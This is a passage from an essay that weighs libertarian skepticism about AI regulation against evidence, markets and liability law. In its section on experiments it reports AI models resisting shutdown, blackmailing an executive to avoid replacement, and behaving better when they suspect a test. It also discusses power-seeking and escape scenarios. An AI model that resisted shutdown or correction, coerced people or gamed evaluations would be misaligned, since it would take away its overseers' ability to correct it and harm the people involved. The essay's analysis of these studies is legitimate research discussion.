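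It is much weaker evidence that the models were safe, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a serious effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, they calculate that they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. By a standard approximation, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

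A study can therefore find no significant difference even when an important one exists, just as a smoke detector that works one time in three can stay silent during a fire. Whether that result should reassure a policymaker depends on how much a missed effect would matter, and here the effect could involve a pathogen.

The trial's researchers supplied the laboratory and simplified some tasks, which made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. But the participants had only four hours of AI training, and 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

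The models in the trial date from mid-2025. Researchers have since built specialised biology systems that make fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the main failures in the trial. Treating the result as settled means assuming that newer models fail in the same way, which the trial cannot show. If skeptics require a new demonstration for each generation of models, developers may always have replaced the models tested by the time the results arrive.

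### The argument for waiting

Skeptics cite many past alarms that they say came to nothing. Casado points to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that many people called too dangerous to release. Companies have since run far more powerful models for years, and he says the effects on security threats have been minimal. He also recalls predictions that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, and says he knows of no meaningful example. The Cato Institute (2024) calls fears about AI a "moral panic" like those that earlier technologies provoked.

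Thierer calls this a technopanic, an intense public and political reaction to a new technology. He blames it partly on psychology, because people judge risks by memorable events and so fear plane crashes more than car crashes. Incentives also contribute, because frightening stories sell, alarming research attracts money, and established companies can use public fear against new competitors. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) apply the idea to AI and count talk of godlike machines and repeated references to *The Terminator* among the signs of a technopanic.

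Other skeptics made similar arguments. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) blames fear of open-source AI for ceding ground to China. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, Schlott (2026) says she is suspicious when everyone suddenly becomes passionate about an issue. The Instapundit blog post *James Pethokoukis* (2026) quotes an article by Pethokoukis, of the American Enterprise Institute, and the blogger adds that rules written in a panic are even worse than other rules.

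False alarms can lead to deaths. In *How Much Precaution Is Wise*, Thierer argues that precaution left people worse off when Japan retreated from nuclear power after the Fukushima accident and when resistance held up Golden Rice, a crop engineered to combat vitamin A deficiency. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) explains that precaution can do harm because inaction carries risks too. He calls a strong precautionary principle "literally paralyzing" because it would forbid inaction as well as action.

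The other reason to wait is that people learn by making mistakes. Thierer takes this argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who objected to "trial without error". If people may not try anything until they know how it will turn out, they can't discover safer methods, and the old hazards remain. A society that permits small failures can correct them before they grow.

The technopanic argument shows that alarm is often unreliable, but a particular alarm may still be justified. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that calling something a technopanic does not mean the technology is harmless, and that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats". People who invest in AI also have an incentive to play down its risks, since they gain when the public worries less.

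The record of false alarms also matters less when the response is cheap or the danger is huge. Suppose that only one alarm in a hundred is true, and that heeding a true alarm prevents the disaster. Heeding all hundred is worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than a hundred times as much as one response. This test would rule out banning every new gadget that frightens people, but it might still justify an incident hotline between governments, which costs very little.

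Learning from mistakes has a limit too, because somebody must survive to correct them. The R Street Institute study quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that trial and error cannot be our approach to existential risks. Sunstein's argument also applies to waiting, since waiting carries a risk.

### Proof before the disaster

Critics say that requiring demonstrated harm is self-defeating. If only catastrophic harm can justify a rule, and someone must demonstrate that harm first, then countries could adopt the rule only after the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent.

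This objection succeeds against anyone who accepts only harm that has already happened as grounds for rules. Mani Basharzad of the Institute of Economic Affairs comes close to that view. According to Townhall's *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* (2026), he objects to regulating AI for effects it could have rather than effects it is having, and concludes, "We should do nothing about AI." A policymaker who followed him could respond to rising fraud but could not prevent the first attack of a new kind.

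This objection works less well against Thierer, who asks that a risk "can be shown" to be probable and *potentially* catastrophic. Such a demonstration does not require victims. His own examples confirm this, since he supports limits on private uranium and grants that autonomous weapons might need precaution, and he does not require harm first in either case. The evidence could come from an experiment like the biology trial, or from a near miss, an incident that causes no grave harm but shows how it could happen.

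Casado wants "real, thorough research on marginal risk", so he accepts experiments in principle, but he has not said what result would be enough. If Hong and colleagues had found that AI tripled the completion rate, he could have replied that the virus was harmless, that the laboratory was unrealistic or that making viruses is an old risk. Each reply might be reasonable, but a condition he can adjust after every experiment is hard to take seriously. He could avoid this problem by stating in advance how large an effect would be enough.

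The Civitas Institute analysis goes further and treats the British cyber tests as sufficient reason for Congress to adopt a "more nuanced, empirically-driven approach". In Hyperdimensional, Ball writes that he remains skeptical of existential risk and opposes pauses and bans, but his exception for catastrophic misuse also does not require a catastrophe to happen first. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, favours "disciplined, rights-respecting, iterative governance". If rules can change in steps, governments can adopt a weak rule on weak evidence, without waiting for proof strong enough to support a ban.

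In *Regulate AI now—or else?*, Pethokoukis discusses the claim that Mythos had revealed real cybersecurity risks and argues for keeping calm. In the article that Instapundit quoted in July, he recommended targeted rules for AI models in government systems and those that handle sensitive data. He accepts that there are genuine security problems, but he wants "safeguards, not suppression".

Researchers can repeat experiments and use them to compare AI with other tools. A near miss provides evidence from outside the laboratory, but it happens only once, and people can always disagree about how close it came to disaster. Both can also make AI seem more dangerous than it is. For example, a model that breaks into a simulated hospital has not faced the real hospital's defenders. A skeptic can therefore reasonably question how well a test predicts real attacks without rejecting all tests. A separate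 problem is that good enough evidence might come too late to act on.

### Whether demonstrated harm would justify an international rule

Thierer's test applies most clearly to international rules, because he used it to assess autonomous weapons in a study of global governance. His concession could support limits on specific uses, though he doubts that rivals would obey a strict treaty. It does not support a general cap on AI training, because he argues that governments can track physical weapons but not computer code.

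The conditions set by Casado and the advocates of regulating use would justify rules beyond American law only where the harm crosses borders. Deepfake fraud may require only cooperation between police forces. But an American law against misuse does not deter a novice abroad from releasing a pathogen, and the disease would spread wherever he released it. Strong evidence that models help such novices would therefore support an international rule better than strong evidence of fraud would.

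The demand for evidence also supports shared testing standards. To show skeptics what AI adds to the danger, governments need comparable trials, enough participants and quick access to new models. One country can begin this work alone, but several could run larger trials and check one another's results. Thierer and Thielman warn, however, that the Sanders-Casar bill's push for agreements on safety standards might lead to restrictions on countries that don't join them. A skeptic could address that worry by supporting an agreement under which governments share methods and results but each decides how to respond.

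## A testable theory of danger, or a market that prices it

Trials with novices measure how much AI helps people do harm, but many people who worry about AI fear that it will escape human control and kill everybody. Andreessen has asked them for a scientific hypothesis. Cowen has asked them for a published mathematical model and wants to know why they don't bet on the disaster they expect.

### Andreessen's three questions

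Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He calls the opposite view unscientific and asks the people who hold it what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says the only answer he usually gets is that he can't prove it won't happen.

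Answering the first two questions might not answer the third. Engineers can show that metal fatigue weakens a wing without knowing when the wing will break. Similarly, testing a hypothesis about how AI systems behave would not show how much of that behaviour is dangerous.

"AI will kill everyone" is a poor hypothesis because, if it were true, nobody would survive to confirm it. But the people who believe it also make claims about what will happen before then, and those can be tested. One is that more capable AI systems will more often pursue goals their operators did not set, and will resist being stopped even when told not to. If researchers looked for this behaviour and never found it, or found that it faded as systems improved, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

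### What experiments have found

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, the models received a message that their computer would shut down if they went on to the next problem. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

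Anthropic tested sixteen models from several developers in the same year. Each model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and had access to its e-mail, which showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures don't measure how often models blackmail people in ordinary use.

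These experiments test the kind of prediction Andreessen asked for, and they count against his claim that AI has no goals. He could reply that a chess program pursues checkmate without wanting anything. But a program could pursue something harmful in the same way, so AI's lack of wants would not be reassuring.

The results are still far from showing that AI could cause human extinction. One plain sentence reduced o3's interference from 79 runs to 7, which suggests much of it came from training that rewards models for finishing tasks. Neither experiment shows that a model could defeat people who were trying to stop it. To test whether the behaviour grows with capability, researchers would have to repeat the same trial on successive generations of models and state beforehand which trend would prove them wrong.

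Anthropic's results also show why the question about the danger zone is hard to answer. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the test understates the danger. A worried person could also dismiss any reassuring result by saying that the model must have recognised the test, which would make the hypothesis as hard to falsify as Andreessen says. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 avoid part of this problem because the victims were real companies, but nobody designed them as experiments.

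### The same test for the skeptics

Andreessen's questions apply to optimists too. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor and later describes AI as mere code that wants nothing. Jacobs also asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted that a technology would turn out badly and, if so, where those people appear in Andreessen's list of past panics.

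Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator who once had "e/acc" in his online profile, gives a clearer example of a view that evidence can't change. Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, reports in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that Narayanan puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". When Shapira asked him to imagine an incident far more shocking than the attack on Hugging Face, Narayanan said he expected much crazier things than that, but still ruled out the death of all humans.

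Under Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Someone who starts at 1 in 100,000, and then sees evidence a thousand times likelier if the danger is real, should move to about 1 percent. No such evidence can move someone who starts at zero, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Narayanan's argument is that many AI systems will compete in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre. It could be wrong, so it supports a low probability rather than zero.

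Some skeptics' predictions have already been tested. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander criticises the psychologist Steven Pinker for doubting, at each new generation of OpenAI's models since 2019, that AI would get much more intelligent. Alexander says his own argument requires only that later models keep improving until they exceed human intelligence. The record supports him on improvement, but it provides much less evidence on whether a more intelligent system would be hostile or beyond control, which Andreessen disputes.

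### Cowen's request for a model

On the podcast EconTalk in 2023, Cowen said he had asked well-informed people for any "actual mathematical model of this process of how the world is supposed to end". He pointed to COVID and climate change, where researchers publish models and test them against data. He said that about twenty years of discussion of AI had produced no such model. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes his remarks and collects replies.

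A model that satisfied Cowen would need explicit assumptions, equations that lead from them to a catastrophe, and data that could count against the model. One person who replied had built a small model in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The builder sent it to Cowen, who agreed that it was cool but not evidence.

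Another suggested the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model, which divides the danger into six steps. Powerful AI agents become feasible by 2070, people have strong incentives to build them, and safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. Some of the unsafe ones then seek power and do enormous damage, they permanently disempower almost everyone, and this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and originally got

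0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5 percent.

This is close to what Verdon wants, a chain of events with a probability at every step, but it falls short of what Cowen wants because Carlsmith chose the numbers by judgment. Halving both 40 percent figures lowers the total to 1.3 percent, and we have no data to show which figures are right. The person who suggested the model also doubted that a single chain suits the problem. With three independent chains of 5 percent each, the chance that at least one runs to the end is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

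Cowen's comparison with COVID sets a high standard, since epidemiologists could fit their equations to earlier epidemics. One respondent called any mathematical model of AI risk at this stage a "pretense of knowledge". Cowen also didn't say how well a model would have to fit the data. Someone opened a prediction market on whether he would publicly acknowledge an adequate model by October 2023, so the outcome depended on his own judgment. Economists have begun to work on the problem. In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, Pethokoukis discusses a paper by the economist Jakub Growiec on scenarios of existential risk and economic growth.

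Scott Alexander had already objected in 2023 to Cowen's reasoning from uncertainty. He described a "safe uncertainty fallacy", in which someone concludes that AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. If astronomers saw an alien starship approaching, not knowing the aliens' plans would be no reason to assume they were friendly. Cowen can reply that he told EconTalk no idea should be dismissed, and that he only wants worried people to join the scientific debate. But developers carry on while the debate continues, so the lack of a model favours them in practice. Alexander's argument doesn't establish that rules would help, either, because if nobody can predict AI, nobody can be sure that a particular rule would make it safer.

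### Why the worried do not short the market

Cowen also challenges people who foresee disaster to act on their beliefs. If they are right, he argues, they should hold some position that gains when share prices fall. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces a November 2024 essay that sets this challenge beside the opposite advice, to buy shares in AI companies. Andreessen has a reason to care about the answer too, since he and Casado discussed why the free market should decide the future of AI in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023).

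In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), Cowen returns to the question and advises worried people to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts and keep the rest of their money in shares. A put is a right to sell at a fixed price until a set date, and it is out of the money when that price is below the current one. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and the right to sell at 70 within a year costs 1. The put pays 30 if the index falls to 40, and the buyer loses 1 if the index stays above 70. The put would not pay out if everybody died, because no one would be left to pay or collect.

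The put therefore pays only if prices fall before it expires and while money still has a use.

| What happens | Share prices | What the put pays |
|---|---|---|
| AI is safe and profitable | Rise | Nothing |
| AI does growing damage in public | Fall while banks still work | A large sum |
| AI enriches companies until people lose control | Rise until the end | Nothing |
| AI takes over without warning | No fall beforehand | Nothing |
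| AI disappoints and the bubble bursts | Fall | A large sum |

The last row is awkward for Cowen's test, because a worried person who bought puts could make a fortune by being wrong about how powerful AI is. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, writes that people who worry about safety believe AI will transform the world and that this carries a real chance of extinction. The first belief matters most to an investor, so in investment terms the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias admits it's "a little embarrassing" for them that their investment advice looks so much like an optimist's. Shapira (2026), in *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air*, puts the chance of doom at 50 percent but expects AI to be wonderful for the economy until it stops obeying people. His view fits the third row, so he has no reason to buy puts.

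Cowen answers each of the usual excuses. Some people tell him they already made money on Nvidia, which Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk* describes as one of two common replies. He says owning shares proves little, because shares can earn a normal return even if their owner is wrong about everything. Others say markets are bad at pricing remote dangers. He replies that puts should then be cheap, and they should buy more of them.

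In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he replies to people who expect a sudden takeover. He finds it strange that they see a danger coming yet believe that, as incidents accumulate, other people won't notice it and market prices won't reflect it. He asks why they hold their view so strongly if the coming evidence will persuade nobody else. He adds that anyone who buys put options with savings and then dies suddenly won't have had to consume less before then.

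This is a good reply to the claim that no warning could ever appear, but it holds only if a warning would lower share prices. A frightening incident could instead raise them by showing investors how capable AI has become. According to the Hindustan Times column *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, fear of hacking has helped lift the shares of security companies such as CrowdStrike, which more than doubled in six months. The column suggests that a bolder trader could bet against the debt of regional banks, which are more exposed to hackers. But it argues that nobody can hedge extinction, because the sellers of that protection wouldn't be alive to pay.

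The strength of Cowen's challenge also depends on how likely someone thinks extinction is. A 10 percent chance within ten years is about 1 percent a year. Even if a crash always came first, the put would have to pay about 95 times its price to break even on those crashes alone, and the put in the example pays 30 times. A 50 percent chance within ten years is 6.7 percent a year, so a payment of 15 times is enough. Cowen's question is therefore much harder to answer for someone who thinks extinction is likely and will come with warnings than for someone who fears a 10 percent chance. The second person might still buy some puts, because crashes short of extinction are more likely than extinction and money is especially useful in a crash.

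Someone who bets that the world will end cannot collect if it does, so the economist Bryan Caplan pays first. In Bet On It's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he gives Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will return $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Ignoring interest, Colburn comes out ahead on average only if the chance of the world ending by then is above 50 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is 10 percent should refuse the bet, so refusing would not show that their worry was insincere.

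### Reading the danger from interest rates

Share prices are a poor gauge of danger because danger lowers them but growth raises them. A simple valuation adds the yearly chance of extinction to the return investors require, subtracts the growth rate of earnings, and divides yearly earnings by the result. If investors require 7 percent, a share is worth 20 times earnings with 2 percent growth and no danger, and also with 5 percent growth and a 3 percent yearly chance of extinction. Shapira makes a similar calculation in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* and gets 20, which he gives as the actual ratio for the S&P 500. He titles his next topic "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me".

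Interest rates are more revealing because growth and danger both push them up. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, and so does someone who may be dead. Lenders then ask for more. In the standard formula,

r = ρ + θg + h.

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is people's impatience, and g is how fast they expect their consumption to grow. The number θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer, and h is the yearly chance that everyone dies.

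Ten percent is a common estimate of the danger. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 percent, and Hinton called that "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. To turn 10 percent in ten years into a yearly hazard, we need the h for which the chance of surviving ten years is 90 percent:

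e^(−10h) = 0.9, so h = −ln(0.9) ÷ 10 ≈ 1.05 percent.

The table assumes an impatience of 1 percent and sets θ at 1.

| Expected growth | Chance of extinction in ten years | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 3.00% |
| 2% | 10% | 4.05% |
| 3.05% | 0 | 4.05% |
| 2% | 50% | 9.93% |
| 10% | 0 | 11.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 12.05% |

A 10 percent chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to real interest rates. Slightly faster growth has the same effect, and if θ were 2, an extra half a point of growth would be enough. Other factors can move rates more. In 2022, US real rates rose by over two points, largely because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

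A high rate could therefore mean that investors expected either riches or death, but a low long-term rate would be evidence that they expected neither. Economists who applied this reasoning to AI in 2023 found that real rates were too low to suggest that investors expected explosive growth or extinction soon. They concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away, or else that investors were badly wrong and people could profit by betting on higher rates. In data from many countries, they found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth, as the formula implies.

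Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple economic model, that would mean investors had lowered their forecasts of growth or had come to think extreme outcomes, either disaster or abundance, were less likely. This is some evidence for Cowen's suspicion that investors don't share the fear, but it comes from a small number of releases and reflects what investors thought before the incidents of 2026.

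Investors who expect a disaster also have little reason to correct the price. If they bet on higher rates and AI makes everyone rich, they make money when they need it least, and if AI kills everyone, they make nothing. They can also be right about AI and still lose money through bad timing. Cowen himself mentions Situational Awareness, an AI-oriented hedge fund that lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026.

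### Whether an answer would support a treaty

Andreessen never promises to accept a rule if somebody answers his questions, and he has a separate reason to refuse an international one. Guzman (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* that Andreessen's essay ends with a call to drive "American and Western AI to absolute global dominance". Confirming the hypothesis that AI systems resist control would not remove that ambition, but it would give him a reason to doubt that a country could control the systems it hoped to dominate with.

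Andreessen's question about the danger zone is still a good one to ask of a treaty, because countries that agree to stop at some point must be able to recognise it. Suppose governments decided that no developer may release a model that interferes with its own shutdown in more than 1 percent of runs after clear instructions. They would need to run the same test in every country and check whether the model had recognised it as a test. Answering Andreessen's question would therefore support shared testing standards long before it supported a cap on training.

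A model of the kind Cowen wants could contribute more directly by showing how much one country can reduce the risk alone. If developers in two countries each cause half of the earlier 10 percent risk, and one country stops while the other carries on at the same speed, the ten-year risk falls only to about 5 percent. If both stop, it falls to nearly zero. The model would have to show that a disaster starting in either country would reach the other, and whether the second country would speed up when the first one stopped. With those two results, it would support a joint limit better than any estimate of the total danger could.

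Market prices don't provide that kind of detail. A real interest rate of 4 percent doesn't show which laboratory is dangerous, and a fall in AI shares might mean that investors expect strict rules rather than a catastrophe. Cowen might not support a treaty even if he found a model of the danger persuasive, because he also worries about giving governments too much control. He answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI.

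## Harms too large for liability law to deter

Even if markets fail to put a price on catastrophe, a court can make a company pay for the harm it does, so many libertarians prefer lawsuits to regulation. Verdon, for example, wants whoever deploys an AI system to be liable for what it does. But if rules are unnecessary because victims can sue, then rules are justified where lawsuits and insurance cannot work. Ball and Buterin both follow this reasoning but arrive at very different rules.

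### What a lawsuit needs in order to deter

A firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. If a product has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 million of damage, the expected damage is $100,000, so the firm should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the danger. No official has to foresee the harm or choose the precaution. Buterin notes in *d/acc* that economists with libertarian leanings often support liability because it is so general.

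Liability can deter harm only if victims can find out who harmed them, a court can reach the responsible party, and that party has the money to pay. These conditions usually hold for an ordinary faulty product but may not for a catastrophe. A firm is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damage it could cause, because no lawsuit can make it pay in full. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a sufficiently bad disaster could leave no working legal system to enforce an award.

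Robert Nozick discussed the moral side of this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defence of a minimal state. He asked why we forbid harmful acts at all, rather than letting people commit them and compensate their victims. Part of his answer is that allowing them would make people afraid. If anyone could break your arm as long as they paid for it, you would worry about it even if nobody ever did. People who were afraid but never had an arm broken would receive no compensation.

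Nozick found risky acts harder to judge. Almost everything we do puts somebody at a little risk, and he saw no principled way to derive from natural rights how probable a harm must be before others may forbid the act. He concluded that people may sometimes forbid a risky activity, but must then compensate anyone whom the ban seriously disadvantages, such as an epileptic who is barred from driving. He had in mind activities that most people do and that matter to their lives. Using AI may soon be one of them, but training the largest models is not, so under his principle developers would probably have little claim to compensation for a limit on training.

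Classical liberals also reach this conclusion from their argument for state-funded defence. An army that protects one resident also protects the neighbours, so few people would pay for it voluntarily and the state has to provide it. The same reasoning applies to protection against an engineered pandemic.

### Ball's exception

Ball uses the defence argument in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, his 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, but he first lists many policies he still opposes. These include new laws on discriminatory, addictive or price-setting algorithms, rules against misinformation, and taxes or regulations to protect jobs from AI. He also rejects pauses and bans on AI development, and most regulation of how businesses and consumers use AI. He has reservations about lawsuits too. He especially dislikes judges and juries second-guessing how a company designed its algorithms, which is where he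 sees American tort law (the law of civil wrongs) heading.

Ball's exception covers extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an advanced AI system. He gives four reasons. First, large-scale death and destruction are bad. Second, national defence is a main reason for having a state. Third, companies have too little incentive to prevent a disaster that costs far more than they are worth. Fourth, the security agencies will not ignore models that somebody could use as weapons, so people who distrust the state should define a narrow role for it before it takes a wide one. He would put private institutions between the government and the leading laboratories.

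The badness of a catastrophe does little by itself to explain why Ball would accept rules, since he opposes rules against many other things that he presumably thinks are bad. The point about incentives explains more, because it shows why his usual answer, existing law and private initiative, would fail here. His prediction about the security agencies would be a reason to write rules even if the danger were small, as long as officials believed it was large.

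Ball leaves out existential risk, by which he means the idea that AI itself would want to kill or enslave humanity. He is skeptical of it, though he says he can't prove a negative. In *2023*, Ball argues that many people who work on AI safety are too vague about how a superintelligent system would do the things they fear. He rejects the idea that a single model could change the world too fast for people to influence what happened. He told the podcaster Wiblin in September 2025 that fitting AI into physical systems takes decades of investment, and that an AI seeking power would probably do better by creating economic value, as successful corporations do, than by staging an uprising.

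These are reasons to think such a disaster unlikely, but they don't show that lawsuits would deter it. If an AI system did $5 trillion of damage without human direction, its developer would go bankrupt just as it would if a hacker had directed the system. Where Ball draws the line for his exception therefore depends on how likely he thinks such a disaster is. Good evidence that AI systems could cause this much damage without human direction would give him the same economic reason to accept rules against it, although he hasn't said that he would accept them.

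### A $5 trillion harm and an $800 billion firm

Ball illustrates the incentive problem with Anthropic, which he values at $800 billion. Suppose it releases a model that somebody uses for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Its owners can lose at most $800 billion, or 16 percent of the harm. The value of a precaution is

to society: cut in probability × damage;

to the firm: cut in probability × damage or the firm's worth, whichever is smaller.

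A precaution that cuts the probability of the attack by one percentage point is worth $50 billion to society but only $8 billion to the firm. If it cost $20 billion, the firm would refuse to pay for it, even though society would gain a net $30 billion.

| What the firm is worth | Most it can lose, as a share of a $5 trillion harm | Value to the firm of a one-point cut in probability |
|---|---|---|
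| $1 billion | 0.02% | $10 million |
| $800 billion | 16% | $8 billion |
| $5 trillion | 100% | $50 billion |

The firm has even less reason to make a disaster smaller. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of the attack, and an emergency plan would limit the damage to $1 trillion. The plan is worth $80 billion to society but nothing to the owners, who lose everything either way. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about a system that kills a million people. Once the damages exceed what the company and its insurers can pay, further harm makes no difference to the company's finances.

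Ball slightly overstates the case when he says a company has little incentive to avoid such harms. A potential saving of $8 billion would justify a great deal of testing and security. Owners would also lose money after a disaster even if nobody sued, because customers would leave. The incentive is too weak mainly for very expensive precautions, such as holding back a profitable model for a year.

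Even in that case, the calculation doesn't show that a regulator would choose well. A rule that forced the firm to spend $60 billion on a one-point cut would waste $10 billion. If a small developer could release an equally dangerous model, a rule that applied only to rich companies would miss the firms with the weakest incentives to prevent harm.

### What moved Ball

Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025. According to Wiblin, Ball was impressed in between by the new abilities of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. He still thought most regulation premature. He argued that democratic governments should react to problems, and that early rules could commit a country to the wrong institutions. He made exceptions for well-defined threats and for measures that would help in almost any future, such as transparency and whistleblower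 protections.

When he spoke to Wiblin, he was less sure about the limits of liability than he is in the 2026 essay. He said you can "definitely" believe markets, insurance and lawsuits deal inefficiently with very unlikely catastrophes. He thought some extra incentive might be needed, but said it was "hard to know". By the time he wrote the essay, he had seen AI systems that might let attackers cripple hospitals and banks, and he expected biological weapons to become a problem soon.

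Both times, he changed his view because of evidence of what AI can do, before any catastrophe had happened. But that evidence explains only part of the change. SB 53 was also a milder bill, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, while SB 1047 would have made developers liable for carelessness. He had also worked in the White House in the meantime, which he describes as a "visceral lesson" in how well suited government is to handling catastrophic risks.

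Ball's argument about incentives supports an international rule better than his argument about national defence does. National defence is a reason for a government to protect its own people, which it can often do alone. The incentive problem gets worse across borders because an American court may collect nothing from a foreign developer, which would push the 16 percent towards zero. If so, other countries' rules matter to Americans. Ball has not drawn this conclusion about AI companies, but he did tell Wiblin that human oversight of automated weapons seemed the most tractable area for international collaboration.

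### Charging for the near miss

The economist Robin Hanson thinks liability can still work if courts penalise smaller accidents heavily enough. His *Foom Liability* addresses "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. He is less worried about this than many people are, and wants a policy that has few drawbacks if the danger is small and helps a lot if it is large. He expects many near misses for every such catastrophe, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails, or one that escapes control but cannot do much damage. Companies that feared large penalties for near misses would take precautions that also made the catastrophe less likely.

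Hanson would make developers strictly liable, which means that victims need not prove carelessness. The law already treats owners of dynamite and pet tigers this way, because courts can't easily say how much care is enough. He would also require insurance, so that developers could prove they were able to pay. Finally, he would add punitive damages by the formula

D = (M + H) × F^N.

D is what the developer owes, and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum above zero, which makes even a tiny harm expensive, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm: self-improvement, acting as an agent, a wide range of abilities, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, a large change in the AI's values, a fight with its owners for control, and theft of other people's property.

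Suppose legislators set M at $1 million and F at 2, and an accident does $10 million of harm. The developer owes $11 million if none of the warning signs were present, $88 million if three were, and about $2.8 billion if all eight were. Hanson later added that victims should receive not much more than D, with the rest going to a much wider group. He probably meant "not much more than H", the harm done, since D is the full amount owed and paying it all to victims would leave nothing for anyone else.

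Whether this deters a catastrophe depends on how common near misses are. In Ball's example, the firm would not pay for $4.2 trillion of the $5 trillion harm. Suppose there are a hundred near misses for every catastrophe, and the same precautions prevent both. An extra penalty of $42 billion for each near miss would then restore the missing incentive, and the firm could pay it. If there were only three, each penalty would have to be $1.4 trillion, which would bankrupt the firm. For a firm this size, the scheme works fully only if there are more than five near misses for each catastrophe.

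Nobody knows that ratio, and it may be lowest for the disasters people fear most. An AI that could deceive its owners well enough to escape might give no sign of trouble beforehand. Heavy penalties also give companies a reason to hide near misses that no outsider has noticed. That would undermine a channel for governments to share information about incidents, because it depends on companies reporting their accidents.

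Insurance would help mainly by giving insurers a financial reason to study the risk and charge careless developers more. A reply to Hanson on LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, proposes that the most ambitious laboratories worldwide should insure themselves against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Even $100 billion would raise the share of Ball's $5 trillion that anyone could pay only from 16 to 18 percent. The reply's author at first took Hanson's scheme for a near-total ban, since a laboratory that no insurer would cover could not operate, but came to prefer it to a pause.

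Skeptics who prefer lawsuits to regulation would still need a lot of new law to make liability deter very large harms. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil explains that current American law requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, and courts or legislatures would have to change both. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and larger punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. It also recommends easing the rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars. Believers in permissionless innovation would find compulsory insurance the hardest of these changes to accept, because developers would need an insurer's approval before starting work.

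### Liability across borders

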